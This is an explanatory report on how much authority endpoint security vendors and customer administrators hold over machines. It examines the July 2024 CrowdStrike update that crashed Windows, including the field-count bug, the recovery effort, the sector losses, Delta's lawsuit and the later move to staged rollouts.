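| Inspect or alter network traffic | Usually | Yes, through policy | Customer's administrator |
| Contain a machine | No | Yes | Customer's analyst, or an automatic rule the customer has enabled |
| Stop a running program | Not for most programs | Yes | Same as containment |
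| Quarantine a file | Not for most files | Yes | Customer's analyst, or the sensor under the customer's policy |
| Run remote commands | No | Yes | Customer's staff with a specific permission |

In some products an AI model can also choose the action, under permissions that the customer has granted.

### How much power depends on the kernel

The four response actions generally don't need a vendor's driver. Containment can use network rules that any sufficiently privileged program may add. Windows enforces these rules in its own kernel code, as it does the firewall rules an administrator adds with an ordinary command-line tool. *Defensive Technology* (text/plain, 2025) illustrates the command-line method. A service with high privileges can also end most programs, move most files and run scripts from user mode.

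Kernel code is more useful for acting early and reliably. A service that can only end programs after they start may act too late to prevent damage. Watkiss notes that a driver can terminate any process, including protected ones. Raymond Chen, a long-serving Microsoft engineer, describes in *How can I make sure the anti-malware software doesn’t terminate my custom service?* (2026) a customer who wanted to guarantee that security software would never stop an important program on its servers. Chen replied that Windows can't offer this, because malware would use the same guarantee. Even if the security software couldn't end the program, its kernel component could keep it from ever getting processor time. The customer's only option is to ask the security vendor for an exception.

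Crashes are the other major difference. However, some kinds of bugs in user-mode security services can also crash a machine, according to CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis: CrowdStrike's Kernel Access and Security Architecture*.

Moving a sensor out of the kernel therefore reduces the harm from accidental crashes much more than the harm from deliberate or mistaken commands. If an administrator contained all 10,000 of a company's laptops by mistake, most of the company's work would stop, whether or not the sensor had a driver. The administrator could reverse this from the console, because each laptop could still reach the vendor's cloud. But a script that deleted files on all 10,000 might do damage that nobody could reverse remotely. For someone worried about misuse, permission to run remote commands may matter more than whether the sensor has a driver.

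### Customer authority and vendor authority

An administrator has authority only over their own organisation's machines, while the vendor's authority over updates covers every customer. At a company with 10,000 machines, an administrator's mistake or stolen password can affect at most those 10,000. CrowdStrike's updates reached 33 million machines in 2022, by the middle estimate of its installed base, or 3,300 times as many.

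The vendor can use this authority without a console. Sophos can turn individual features on or off with settings called flags, and Watkiss says it can quickly disable a feature for one customer, one version of the software or all users worldwide. This helps in an emergency, because turning off a faulty feature is much faster than sending everyone new software. It also lets Sophos change what the software does on a customer's machines without the customer's involvement.

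Reed gives the example of a Sophos feature that extends the company's ransomware protection to a disk format common on USB drives. Sophos distributed the code to customers between 21 May and 6 June 2024 with the feature turned off, then turned it on in stages between 10 and 26 June. During those 16 days, customers' machines began to block an activity they had previously allowed, without receiving any new software.

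Sophos's content updates include detection rules and whole machine-learning engines as well as flags, according to its *Content updates FAQ*. Reed acknowledges in *Content updates and product architecture* that such updates either change which code runs or are code themselves. CrowdStrike's content files are more limited, because the system that matches their patterns can't write its own instructions or do general arithmetic, according to CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024). These files can't give the sensor new abilities, but they can change when it uses the ones it has.

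CrowdStrike's sensor checks that each content file came from CrowdStrike's servers and that nobody has altered it since. These checks protect customers against outsiders who try to send false updates, but not against CrowdStrike's own mistakes, because a faulty file that CrowdStrike released would pass both.

Customers can limit the vendor's authority to some extent. Sophos manages content updates by default but releases each in three stages, and customers can choose which stage their machines belong to. Avanet, a reseller, notes that only the two highest administrator roles can change this setting. Customers can also select a fixed version of the software, which freezes the flags as well. Trellix gives customers more control over new versions of its software, which reach a machine only when the customer's administrator schedules or installs them. But a machine that receives detection rules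 late is exposed to new attacks for longer. Most organisations also lack the staff to test several updates a day, so many will leave the timing to the vendor.

The two kinds of authority can also overlap. A customer that pays the vendor or another firm to manage its security may let that firm's analysts contain machines and run commands. An analyst who serves 200 such customers could have console authority over all of them, which is a wider reach than one organisation's administrator has but a narrower one than the vendor's update channel has.

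Even without such a contract, the customer's instructions usually travel through the vendor's cloud. When an analyst at a bank contains a laptop, the vendor's servers check the analyst's permissions and pass the command to the sensor. If those servers accepted a false command, or sent a real one to the wrong customers, the sensors might obey it. How well the vendor separates its customers from one another, and how many of its own employees can cross that separation, matter as much as the permissions the customer sees in the console. Customers have little means of checking the separation or the employees' access.

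## How one CrowdStrike update crashed Windows in July 2024

The content file that crashed Windows on 19 July 2024 came from CrowdStrike's own servers and had passed CrowdStrike's checks. It triggered a bug that had been in the Falcon sensor's code since February without being triggered for almost five months.

On 28 February 2024, CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of its Windows sensor, which could detect attacks that misuse named pipes, the channels programs use to pass data to each other. Windows and ordinary programs use named pipes all the time, and so do the tools that intruders use to control computers they have broken into. CrowdStrike therefore wanted to tell the harmless pipes from the malicious ones.

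### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

Each type of event has a template, which is a numbered list of fields. Each detection rule fills in a template with patterns. When an event of that type occurs, the sensor's code supplies the actual values, and the interpreter compares them with the rule's patterns.

The named-pipe template defined 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis documents this mismatch but doesn't explain how it arose.

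The mismatch was harmless at first because a rule can put a wildcard in any field, and the interpreter doesn't have to look up a field's value if the wildcard will accept anything. The invented example below reproduces the problem with three fields and two values.

```
values     = ["pipe_7", "notes.exe"]             # the code supplies two
april_rule = ["pipe_7", "notes.exe", ANYTHING]   # the definition has three
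july_rule  = ["pipe_7", "notes.exe", "admin"]

for i in 0, 1, 2:
    if rule[i] is ANYTHING:
        continue                                 # never looks at values[i]
    compare(rule[i], values[i])                  # i = 2 is past the end
```

With `april_rule`, the loop skips the third field and finishes normally. With `july_rule`, it tries to read a third value that doesn't exist. Many programming languages would stop the program with an error. CrowdStrike wrote the interpreter in C++, which doesn't check for this unless the programmer adds a check, so the processor reads whatever comes next in memory.

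CrowdStrike sent customers the first named-pipe rule on 5 March and three more between 8 and 24 April. All four had a wildcard in the 21st field. On 19 July it sent two more in a new version of content file 291. These rules were meant to catch malicious pipes that CrowdStrike had recently seen in attacks, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). One of them compared the 21st field with a specific value.

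The July file matched CrowdStrike's definition of the template, although CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) makes it sound malformed by describing the sensor as expecting 20 fields and the update as providing 21. The error was in the sensor's code, which since February had expected one field fewer than the definition specified.

### Inside the crash

The interpreter receives the 20 values as a list of memory addresses, each pointing to a piece of text. When the July rule called for a 21st value, the interpreter took the data after the 20th address and treated it as another address. The code checked for a zero address, which would have meant there was no text to read, but this address was not zero and did not point to valid memory. When the interpreter tried to read from it in kernel mode, Windows stopped the machine.

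CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to recover from problematic content. It couldn't recover from this error because, according to the Windows debugger's standard description, the error "cannot be protected by try-except", the usual way for a program to catch its own errors and carry on.

Microsoft examined crash reports from customers' machines and confirmed that CrowdStrike's main driver had read past the end of its data. It also found that the driver had opened file 291, but didn't trace how the file's contents led to the bad read. The technical details Microsoft published help show the connection. In both its example and CrowdStrike's, the driver fails at the same instruction, and the processor register that CrowdStrike says held the position in the list contains 20. The code counts from zero, so this is the 21st entry.

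Evidence from outside CrowdStrike also supports its account of the crash's immediate cause, but the company is the main source for what happened internally, including which tests it ran and what they covered.

### Release and withdrawal

| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | CrowdStrike releases sensor 7.11, which contains the mismatch |
| 5 March | The template passes a stress test, and the first rule goes to customers |
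| 8–24 April | Three more rules go to customers |
| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | CrowdStrike releases the new version of file 291 |
| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike withdraws it and supplies a working version |
| 22 July | CrowdStrike introduces automated repair |
| 24 July | More than 97% of Windows sensors are online |
| 29 July | About 99% of Windows sensors are online |

The July file could crash only Windows machines that had sensor 7.11 or later and downloaded the file during the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it. Those machines crashed at the next named-pipe event after the file arrived. Ordinary programs use named pipes often, so most machines probably crashed soon after the download.

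At the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, Representative Mark Green asked whether AI had decided to launch the update. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said it had not, and that the release had followed a standard process. Green later asked in writing how much CrowdStrike relied on AI or automation to update its products. The company replied only that AI had not caused the incident. The role of automation in its releases therefore remains unclear, but the failure can be explained without AI.

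Withdrawing the file protected machines that hadn't yet downloaded it. It helped machines that had already crashed much less, because the sensor stores content files on disk. Each time one of these machines restarted, Windows loaded CrowdStrike's driver early, the driver read the stored file, and the machine crashed again. CrowdStrike's servers had the working version, but a machine had to stay up long enough to connect to the internet and download it.

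Some machines downloaded the newer file after a restart, before they could crash again. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart affected machines on a wired network, because they would get online considerably faster than over Wi-Fi. Once a machine had the newer file, its sensor used it, and the old one could stay on the disk harmlessly. Microsoft's *KB5042421*, a support page, mentions customers whose machines recovered after several restarts.

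For the rest, remote command sessions were no help, because they work only on a machine that is running.

### Repairing machines by hand

To repair a computer manually under Microsoft's instructions, a technician started it in safe mode, which loads only a minimal set of drivers. The technician then opened a command window, deleted every file in the CrowdStrike folder whose name began with "C-00000291", and restarted the computer normally.

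The number of machines made recovery difficult. Krebs on Security (2024), a cybersecurity news site, reported on the day of the failure that someone had to apply the fix to each one separately. If a repair takes 15 minutes, 1,000 machines take 250 hours, or about a week's work for six technicians. Representative Mike Ezell, whose district is in south Mississippi, pointed out that in rural areas the right technician could have taken days to arrive. Meyers told Ezell that he had offered to drive ten hours to help one customer.

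Disk encryption slowed the repair. Many companies use BitLocker, a Windows feature that scrambles a disk's contents so that a thief can't read them. A security chip in the computer typically unlocks the disk automatically when Windows starts as usual, but BitLocker may ask for a recovery key when someone starts the computer in a different way, as the repair required. The key has 48 characters and is different for each machine. SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors online threats, described BitLocker as the major obstacle to a quick recovery for many organisations.

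Companies usually store these keys centrally, but the outage prevented some from accessing theirs, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. A company whose keys were on a crashed server would have had to repair that server before its laptops.

At the accounting firm Grant Thornton Australia, the update crashed hundreds of PCs and more than 100 servers, all encrypted with BitLocker. Rob Woltz, an engineer there, remembered that a PC treats a barcode scanner as a keyboard while starting up. The firm bought a scanner from an office supply shop and scanned the BitLocker recovery keys as barcodes instead of typing them. The firm was running again within a few hours, TechSpot reported.

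On 20 July, CrowdStrike published an experimental method for customers who didn't have the keys to their encrypted disks. Windows offers a recovery screen after repeated crashes, and a technician could use it to skip the request for the key and set the computer to start in safe mode. Pascal Gujer, a security researcher who tested the method, told TechTarget that it didn't break the encryption. The security chip still unlocked the disk, and the technician still had to sign in. If the customer had also protected the chip with a PIN, the technician needed that too.

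Microsoft released a tool that automated the repair from a USB drive. Microsoft's *KB5042429* (2024) describes two versions. One started a small repair system from the drive and deleted the faulty file, which didn't require an administrator's password but could require the BitLocker key. The other started the computer in safe mode, which was less likely to require the key, but someone with an administrator account had to sign in and run the repair. Some companies block USB drives, so Microsoft also provided a way to start computers over a network. The affected computer had to be on the same section of the network as the repair server, preferably connected by cable.

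Virtual servers in a data centre were easier to reach. An administrator could remotely disconnect a crashed server's virtual disk, attach it to a working server, delete the file and reconnect the disk to the original server. They could also restore a copy of the disk from before 04:09 UTC on 19 July, but they would lose any data saved after the copy was made.

### How quickly machines came back

CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July. On 23 July it added the July file to a list of known bad files in its cloud. According to CrowdStrike, this could stop a machine from crashing repeatedly if it had a strong network connection. CrowdStrike applied the change for its commercial customers in the US and Europe, but customers on its government cloud systems had to request it.

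Meyers testified that automation accounted for most of the recovery and was available "within the next day or so". His prepared statement gives the date as 22 July, three days after the failure. By then, customers had spent a weekend repairing machines by hand, but the published figures aren't detailed enough to show how many they had fixed.

CrowdStrike measured the recovery by comparing the number of Windows sensors online with the number before the update. The figure was above 97% on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July. It normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is close to what a full recovery would produce.

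However, these percentages cover all Windows sensors, including the many that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly the affected machines recovered. If CrowdStrike had 33 million Windows sensors, 97% online would leave about 1 million offline, equal to roughly 12% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed. The 33 million is a rough estimate of CrowdStrike's installed base in 2022, and a larger base would mean more machines offline.

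Also, a sensor coming back online shows only that the computer starts and can reach CrowdStrike. An airline's check-in computers might all be running again while staff were still clearing a backlog of cancelled flights.

### Why no safeguard caught the fault

CrowdStrike had many opportunities to find the mismatch before July or to limit the damage afterwards.

| Safeguard | Why it didn't work |
|---|---|
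| Check when building the sensor | CrowdStrike's tools didn't compare the number of fields in the definition with the number of values in the code |
| Automated tests during development | All 12 test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Microsoft's driver certification | It used the content files available at the time, before the July file existed |
| Staged rollout of sensor 7.11 | The code ran normally because no rule used the 21st field |
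| Stress test on 5 March | The test rule accepted any value in every field |
| Experience with the first four rules | All four had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Content Validator | It checked the July rules against the definition, which wrongly promised 21 values |
| Trial of each new rule on a working sensor | CrowdStrike didn't require one after a template's first rule |
| Limit check in the interpreter | The code didn't check whether a requested value was beyond the end of the list |
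| Error handling in the interpreter | It couldn't catch this kind of memory error |
| Staged rollout of content updates | CrowdStrike sent the file to all customers in one session |
| Customers' version-delay settings | They applied to sensor releases, not content updates |

The development tests, the stress test and the first four rules all missed the fault because none of them checked the 21st value. The safeguards were therefore not independent, although Meyers's phrase for the failure, "kind-of a perfect storm", suggests that several unlikely problems happened to coincide. Each success made CrowdStrike more confident while adding almost no evidence that the 21st field worked. CrowdStrike's preliminary review lists the March testing, the earlier releases and trust in the Content Validator as the company's grounds for sending out the July rules.

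The Content Validator had a similar weakness. It could detect a rule that departed from the template's definition, but in this case the definition didn't match the code. Meyers testified that CrowdStrike had used its validation process for over a decade and that, to his knowledge, this kind of problem had never appeared. That record is good evidence that the process catches the kinds of mistakes that came up during those years, but weaker evidence that it would catch a mismatch between a new template's definition and its code.

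CrowdStrike could have found the fault by loading the July file onto a single Windows machine with sensor 7.11 and waiting for a program to use a named pipe, which would have crashed the machine. Representative Robert Menendez told the hearing that "basic quality assurance practices" could have prevented the failure. In its written answers, CrowdStrike denied that a lack of quality control was to blame and pointed to its testing and to Microsoft's certification of its code. That certification couldn't cover a content file that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

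The version-delay settings may have given customers false confidence. A bank could keep its payment servers two sensor versions behind so that other customers would run into any problems first, but those servers would still have received the July content file at the same time as everyone else's. The delay could have protected them only by keeping them on a version older than 7.11, which by then had been out for almost five months.

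CrowdStrike's root cause analysis lists six findings, covering the sensor's code, its testing and the way updates are released. None of them concerns what a sensor should do after its machine crashes several times in a row. A sensor that counted failed starts could have gone back to the April version of file 291 without a network connection or a technician. Representative Eric Swalwell told the hearing that the security company Symantec had developed an automatic way to get Windows working again after a Symantec update caused crashes in 2007.

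## What the July 2024 failure shows about the size of one vendor's reach

The number of machines that crashed in the July 2024 failure gives a minimum for CrowdStrike's installed base. Estimating the base from revenue would require a guess about price.

### Where the figure of 8.5 million comes from

In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), posted the day after the failure, Microsoft put the number of affected Windows devices at 8.5 million and said that this was "less than one percent" of the total. The post doesn't explain how Microsoft arrived at this estimate.

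Microsoft must have arrived at its figure of 8.5 million machines by scaling up crash reports or by using other data, such as the number of machines that stopped contacting its servers. Windows can send Microsoft a report after a blue screen, and Microsoft could search these reports for the distinctive pattern of the CrowdStrike crashes. But Microsoft said in its later technical analysis that the machines that sent reports were only a subset of the 8.5 million, because it samples the reports and gets them only from customers who choose to share them.

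Scaling up from a sample of crash reports can introduce large errors. As an invented example, suppose Microsoft received 425,000 reports, assumed that half of all machines share them, and sampled one in ten of those. Each report would then represent 20 machines, for a total of 8.5 million. If only 40% of machines actually shared reports, the total would be 10.6 million. Companies that buy expensive security software may well be less willing than average to send crash data to Microsoft, so an estimate made this way could be too low.

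The meaning of "affected" is also unclear. A laptop that crashed once and then downloaded the corrected file may count the same as a server that a technician had to repair by hand.

Members of Congress and many journalists have repeated Microsoft's estimate of 8.5 million devices, but the repetition adds no independent evidence. Microsoft also had some reason to prefer a small number, since the blue screens were on its operating system, and it stressed in its post that this "was not a Microsoft incident". The true number is probably between 5 and 15 million, although that range is a judgement, not a figure published by Microsoft.

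### Why CrowdStrike's Windows base must be larger

If Microsoft's estimate is about right, CrowdStrike's Falcon was installed on at least 8.5 million Windows machines, and almost certainly many more, because machines that were offline for the whole 78 minutes or had an older sensor didn't crash. The crashes don't show how many Macs and Linux servers run Falcon.

The time of day probably saved many machines. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC, which was 12:09 a.m. in New York, 9:09 p.m. in Los Angeles, and 5:09 a.m. in London. Most office laptops in those cities would have been closed. In Sydney, it was 2:09 p.m. on a Friday, during working hours.

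The timing also affected which machines crashed. Servers, airport check-in systems and hospital workstations often run all night, so they were more likely than office laptops to be online when the file arrived. The 8.5 million machines that crashed therefore probably included an unusually large share that other people depended on at that hour.

CrowdStrike's revenue suggests that its software ran on 20 to 66 million machines in 2022, with a middle estimate of 33 million. The machines that crashed in July 2024 would be 13% to 43% of that total, or about 26% using the middle estimate. The comparison is loose, because the revenue estimate includes Macs and Linux machines and the installed base had probably grown by 2024. Still, a faulty file released at noon in New York could plausibly have crashed two or three times as many machines.

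### Speed, and what "less than one percent" implies

Dividing 8.5 million machines by 78 minutes gives an average of about 109,000 a minute, or 1,800 a second. The rate was likely higher at the start and lower towards the end, because sensors that were already connected probably received the file early. Some machines may have downloaded the file within the 78 minutes but crashed a little later.

At this rate, a person has little time to intervene. Even if CrowdStrike had noticed the crashes and withdrawn the file after ten minutes, about 1.1 million machines would have crashed, based on the average rate, and more if most downloads came early. Withdrawing a bad update quickly is much less effective than initially sending it to fewer machines.

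If the 8.5 million affected machines were less than 1% of all Windows machines, as Microsoft said, then there were more than 850 million Windows machines in the world. The affected share would be 0.85% if the total were 1 billion and 0.57% if it were 1.5 billion.

Either share makes the failure sound minor, partly because the total includes home computers, which rarely run Falcon. If organisations owned a third of 1 billion Windows machines, and all the crashes were among those, the share would be about 2.6%. That is still small, so the damage must have depended mostly on which machines crashed. In its post, Microsoft also attributes the damage to CrowdStrike's use by enterprises that "run many critical services".

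### Losses by sector

The most detailed loss estimate comes from Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure. Its *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) covers the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, except Microsoft.

| Fortune 500 sector | Estimated direct loss ($ million) | Companies disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 1,938 | About three quarters |
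| Banking | 1,149 | About three quarters |
| Airlines | 860 | All six |
| Manufacturing | 36 | About 6 of 130 |
| All sectors | 5,400 | 125, or a quarter |

The release does not give the number of manufacturers, but a total of $36 million at an average of $6 million each works out to six companies. Health and banking together had 57% of the losses but only 20% of the revenue. Airlines lost 0.46% of a year's revenue and manufacturers about 0.001%, so airlines' losses were more than 400 times as large relative to revenue.

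An airline can't build up a stock of flights to cover an outage. If its crew-scheduling system is down for a morning, it has to refund passengers and find hotel rooms, and its aircraft end the day in the wrong cities. A factory whose office computers crash may be able to keep producing and catch up on the paperwork later. But if only six large manufacturers suffered any disruption, most of the sector either didn't use Falcon widely or had few machines online that night, and we can't tell which from the figures.

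Parametrix published its estimate on 24 July, five days after the failure, when many companies didn't yet know their own losses, so it used a model. The inputs included past records of cloud outages and live monitoring of the status pages of more than 6,000 technology companies, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). The report doesn't give the formula that turns hours of disruption into dollars, so nobody outside the company can check the total. It also leaves out losses that spread from one company to its customers and suppliers, so the true figure would be higher.

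Parametrix has a commercial interest too. It estimated that ordinary cyber insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion loss, and it sells a different kind of policy for this sort of event. A large, mostly uninsured loss makes such a policy more appealing. The estimate is still worth considering, but its ranking of sectors deserves more confidence than its total.

Other firms' estimates of insured losses overlap with Parametrix's range of $540 million to $1.08 billion, but they are a weak check because they are so wide. Fortune (2024) reported that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter expected $300 million to $1 billion and the risk analysis firm CyberCube expected $400 million to $1.5 billion. If insurance covers 10% to 20% of losses, Guy Carpenter's range is consistent with total losses anywhere from $1.5 billion to $10 billion.

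Even a rough estimate of the losses shows that the price of security software is a poor measure of how much depends on it. If Fortune 500 companies had owned all 8.5 million affected machines, their $5.4 billion in losses would come to $635 per machine. Other organisations owned many of the machines, so the Fortune 500's average loss per machine was higher. Customers were probably paying CrowdStrike between $30 and $100 a year per machine.

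The estimates also show that a customer list predicts disruption poorly. Fortune reported that nearly 60% of the Fortune 500 used CrowdStrike, but Parametrix found disruption at only 25%. Even if all the disrupted companies were customers, more than half of CrowdStrike's customers in the group had no disruption that Parametrix could detect. Some presumably had Falcon on only some of their computers, and others may have recovered before opening time.

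Technology companies did better than their dependence on computers would suggest. On 19 July, 700 of the companies that Parametrix monitors reported a problem, compared with about 300 on a normal working day. Some earlier cloud outages had produced more than 1,000 such reports. Parametrix attributes the difference to these companies mostly running Linux on their cloud servers. It finds that hospitals, by contrast, were more exposed to the CrowdStrike failure than they are to failures at the big cloud providers. An organisation that assessed only its cloud suppliers would have missed the risk from CrowdStrike.

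### Hospitals

A 2025 study in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* measured the disruption at US hospitals without relying on the hospitals' own reports. Many hospital systems have addresses that anyone on the internet can contact, including some that exchange patient records in a standard format called FHIR. The researchers probed these addresses at regular intervals and recorded which ones stopped responding.

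Researchers found interruptions at at least 759 hospitals during the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. More than a fifth of the outages they observed involved services they classed as patient-facing, meaning services that patients use or that staff use to treat them.

Probing from outside is objective, but it can undercount or overcount. It misses computers that aren't visible from the internet, such as the workstation where a nurse looks up a prescription, and those were the kind of machine most likely to run Falcon on Windows. It can also include unrelated outages, because probes don't show why a service stopped responding. Microsoft's Azure cloud had a separate outage in its Central US region on 18 July, the day before, and hospitals also take systems offline for maintenance.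 The figure of 759 is good evidence of widespread disruption, but it doesn't show how many hospitals had Falcon crashes or whether any patient was harmed.

One failed system can also delay work on systems that are still running. To read a scan, a radiology department needs its scanner, image archive and patient record system to work together. Staff at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, had to catch up on electronic medical records after the outage, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. Clinicians write on paper when the record system is down, so staff still have records to update after the computers restart.

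### Why Delta lost more than United

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days and United about 1,500, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Both airlines received the same file on the same night. Most other airlines restored their systems after a few hours and their normal flight schedules within a few days.

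The same vendor error can therefore do several times as much damage at one customer as at another, depending on which systems crash and how well the customer can recover. Delta's losses reflect both CrowdStrike's reach and Delta's own preparation, and the two companies dispute, among other things, how much each factor contributed.

Delta Air Lines (2024) told US regulators that the failure would cost it $380 million in revenue, mainly from refunds and compensation, and $170 million in extra expenses. The cancelled flights saved it $50 million on fuel, so the net cost was $500 million, or about $71,000 per cancelled flight. Delta was already preparing legal claims when it published these figures, so it had a reason to estimate high.

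Delta's loss is 58% of the total that Parametrix had estimated two weeks earlier for all six airlines. If both figures are right, the other five lost $72 million each on average. That is plausible given how much faster they recovered, but it would make Parametrix's average of $143 million per airline a poor estimate for any of the six.

Two years later, even the insured losses are in dispute. United says that seven insurers paid its claim and that one, Homesite, refused to pay its $5 million share, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Homesite says third parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. If that is true, others bore part of the loss that public estimates attribute to an airline.

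### Delta's lawsuit and who pays

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, and CrowdStrike has sued Delta. Delta's claims include breach of contract, computer trespass and gross negligence. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike "cut corners" on testing, according to ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*.

In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed part of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike and let the rest continue. News reports differed on who had won. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) emphasised that Delta could pursue much of its suit, including gross negligence, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* focused on the loss of Delta's claims of intentional misrepresentation and fraud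 by omission.

The surviving negligence claim rests on Delta's allegation that testing the update "on one computer" would have revealed the error, as the judge put it in a ruling Stempel covered for Reuters. CrowdStrike's own account of the bug supports this. But at that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would be enough for a case. Whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent remains undecided. In its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) described the case as still in discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence before a trial.

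Proving gross negligence might let Delta recover more than its contract with CrowdStrike would otherwise allow. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects the contract to cap any damages in the "single-digit-millions of dollars". Even $9 million would be less than 2% of what Delta says it lost. The case may therefore help settle how much a security vendor has to pay when its mistake costs a customer far more than the software did.

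Passengers have had less success against CrowdStrike. A federal court dismissed their suit in June 2025 because US law bars state-law claims related to airline services, even when passengers bring them against a supplier "rather than against the airlines themselves", as CrowdStrike quoted from the order. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown sparked by CrowdStrike* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that the Department of Transportation had closed its investigation of how Delta treated passengers and did not seek a penalty.

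So far, CrowdStrike has paid for only a small part of the damage. The quarterly report and CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual accounts, show that the failure cost the company about $196 million in legal and other expenses from July 2024 to April 2026, after expected insurance payments. That is less than 4% of Parametrix's estimate for the Fortune 500 alone, although it excludes the special packages CrowdStrike offered to customers. A vendor that bears so little of the cost has less financial reason to prevent such failures than its customers would want, though the damage to its reputation also matters.

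### Disruption is different from control

The failure is strong evidence that, within about an hour, CrowdStrike could disable millions of machines that hospitals, banks and airlines depended on. It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone could use CrowdStrike's software to control those machines.

Disabling a machine is easier than controlling it. A crash requires only one error that the sensor can't recover from, and the same error can crash a bank's server and a hotel's reception computer. To control both, someone would need the sensor to keep working and carry out instructions suited to each machine. Nobody could use a crashed computer to copy files, spy on its owner or attack other computers, and CrowdStrike itself lost contact with each crashed machine until the machine restarted.

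The July file could not have done those things, because it held only patterns for the sensor to match. Falcon's remote command sessions are more powerful, but the failure didn't show whether someone inside CrowdStrike, or an intruder in its systems, could send commands to all customers at once.

The July 2024 failure also did not test how long misuse could go unnoticed, because blue screens at airports alerted the world within hours. Someone who wanted lasting access would avoid any visible effect, so the 78 minutes CrowdStrike took to respond are no guide to how quickly it would discover a quiet intrusion.

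During the recovery, the sensor couldn't stop technicians from deleting CrowdStrike's files in safe mode, which suggests that owners could eventually remove security software that was being used against them. But CrowdStrike and Microsoft helped with the repair, whereas an attacker in control of the software would have tried to stop it, and might have erased data or stolen passwords first. Deleting the July file was enough to repair a machine, and customers' data was left intact, so the failure doesn't set an upper limit on disruption.

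Most customers weren't trying to get rid of CrowdStrike. The standard repair removed the faulty file but left Falcon installed, so CrowdStrike again had access to every machine repaired this way. The company's revenue for the quarter to April 2026 was 26% higher than a year earlier.

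## What staged updates and Microsoft's move out of the kernel change

Most of CrowdStrike's customers kept Falcon after July 2024, so the harm another faulty update could do to them depends on what CrowdStrike and Microsoft have changed since. CrowdStrike fixed the bug and began releasing content updates in stages, so that a bad update reaches fewer machines. Microsoft made staged updates a condition of its programme for security vendors. It also built a way for their products to monitor and block activity while running outside the kernel, where a crash does less damage to the machine.

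### Repairs to Falcon

According to its root cause analysis, CrowdStrike added a bounds check to the interpreter on 25 July 2024, so that it confirms a value exists before reading it. On 27 July, CrowdStrike's build tools began comparing the number of fields in each template with the number of values in the code. This check found no other mismatches on any operating system. CrowdStrike also corrected the named-pipe code to supply all 21 values, and planned to have both sensor fixes ready for existing customers by 9 August.

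CrowdStrike also changed its testing. Automated tests now try a specific pattern in every field, and the company tests every new rule before release, not only the first rule for a template. CrowdStrike says the July failure is "now incapable of recurring", which is believable because several of these repairs would each have prevented it. But most of them deal with mistakes CrowdStrike already knows about. The staged rollout is more valuable because it also limits the harm from faults nobody has thought of.

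CrowdStrike now sends a new rule to a small trial group, then to a series of larger groups called rings. After each step, it waits and collects data from the sensors. If machines are crashing, slowing down or raising false alarms, it can withdraw the rule before the next ring receives it.

### How much a small first group helps

If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to 1% of machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. At 15 minutes per machine, technicians would have needed about 21,000 hours to repair them by hand instead of 2.1 million. Staging would not have shortened the time needed to repair each machine.

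How many machines staging protects also depends on whether the vendor notices the fault before the next group gets the file. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the July file. The table below applies that time to a hypothetical rollout that reaches 1% of machines, then 10%, 50% and 100%, with equal waits between the steps. The last column shows how long staging would delay a working rule for the average machine.

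| Wait between steps | Share reached after 78 minutes | Machines crashed | Average wait for a good rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.5 million | None |
| 15 minutes | 100% | 8.5 million | 36 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 4.25 million | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 1 hour | 10% | 850,000 | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| 2 hours | 1% | 85,000 | 4 hours 47 minutes |

A staged rollout with 15-minute steps wouldn't have saved any machines in July. For a fault that shows up at once, a better schedule would hold the file at 1% for two hours and then release it to everyone. That would also have limited the crashes to 85,000, and the average wait for a good rule would be about two hours instead of nearly five. The intermediate steps are useful for faults that appear more slowly or rarely.

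A vendor also has to watch each group separately. The total number of Falcon sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the total might look normal even if an entire 1% group went offline. The failure would be obvious in that group's own figures.

Staged updates are less likely to catch rare faults. If an update crashes one machine in 10,000 and the vendor has 33 million machines, the first 1% would produce about 33 crashes, which the vendor could mistake for ordinary hardware trouble. The full rollout would produce 3,300. If the fault appears only on machines running a particular hospital program, a first group with no hospitals in it won't reveal it. David Weston, who was responsible for operating system security at Microsoft, said in CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment* that each group needs a suitable mix of machines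 to avoid "false assumptions about geolocation, hardware".

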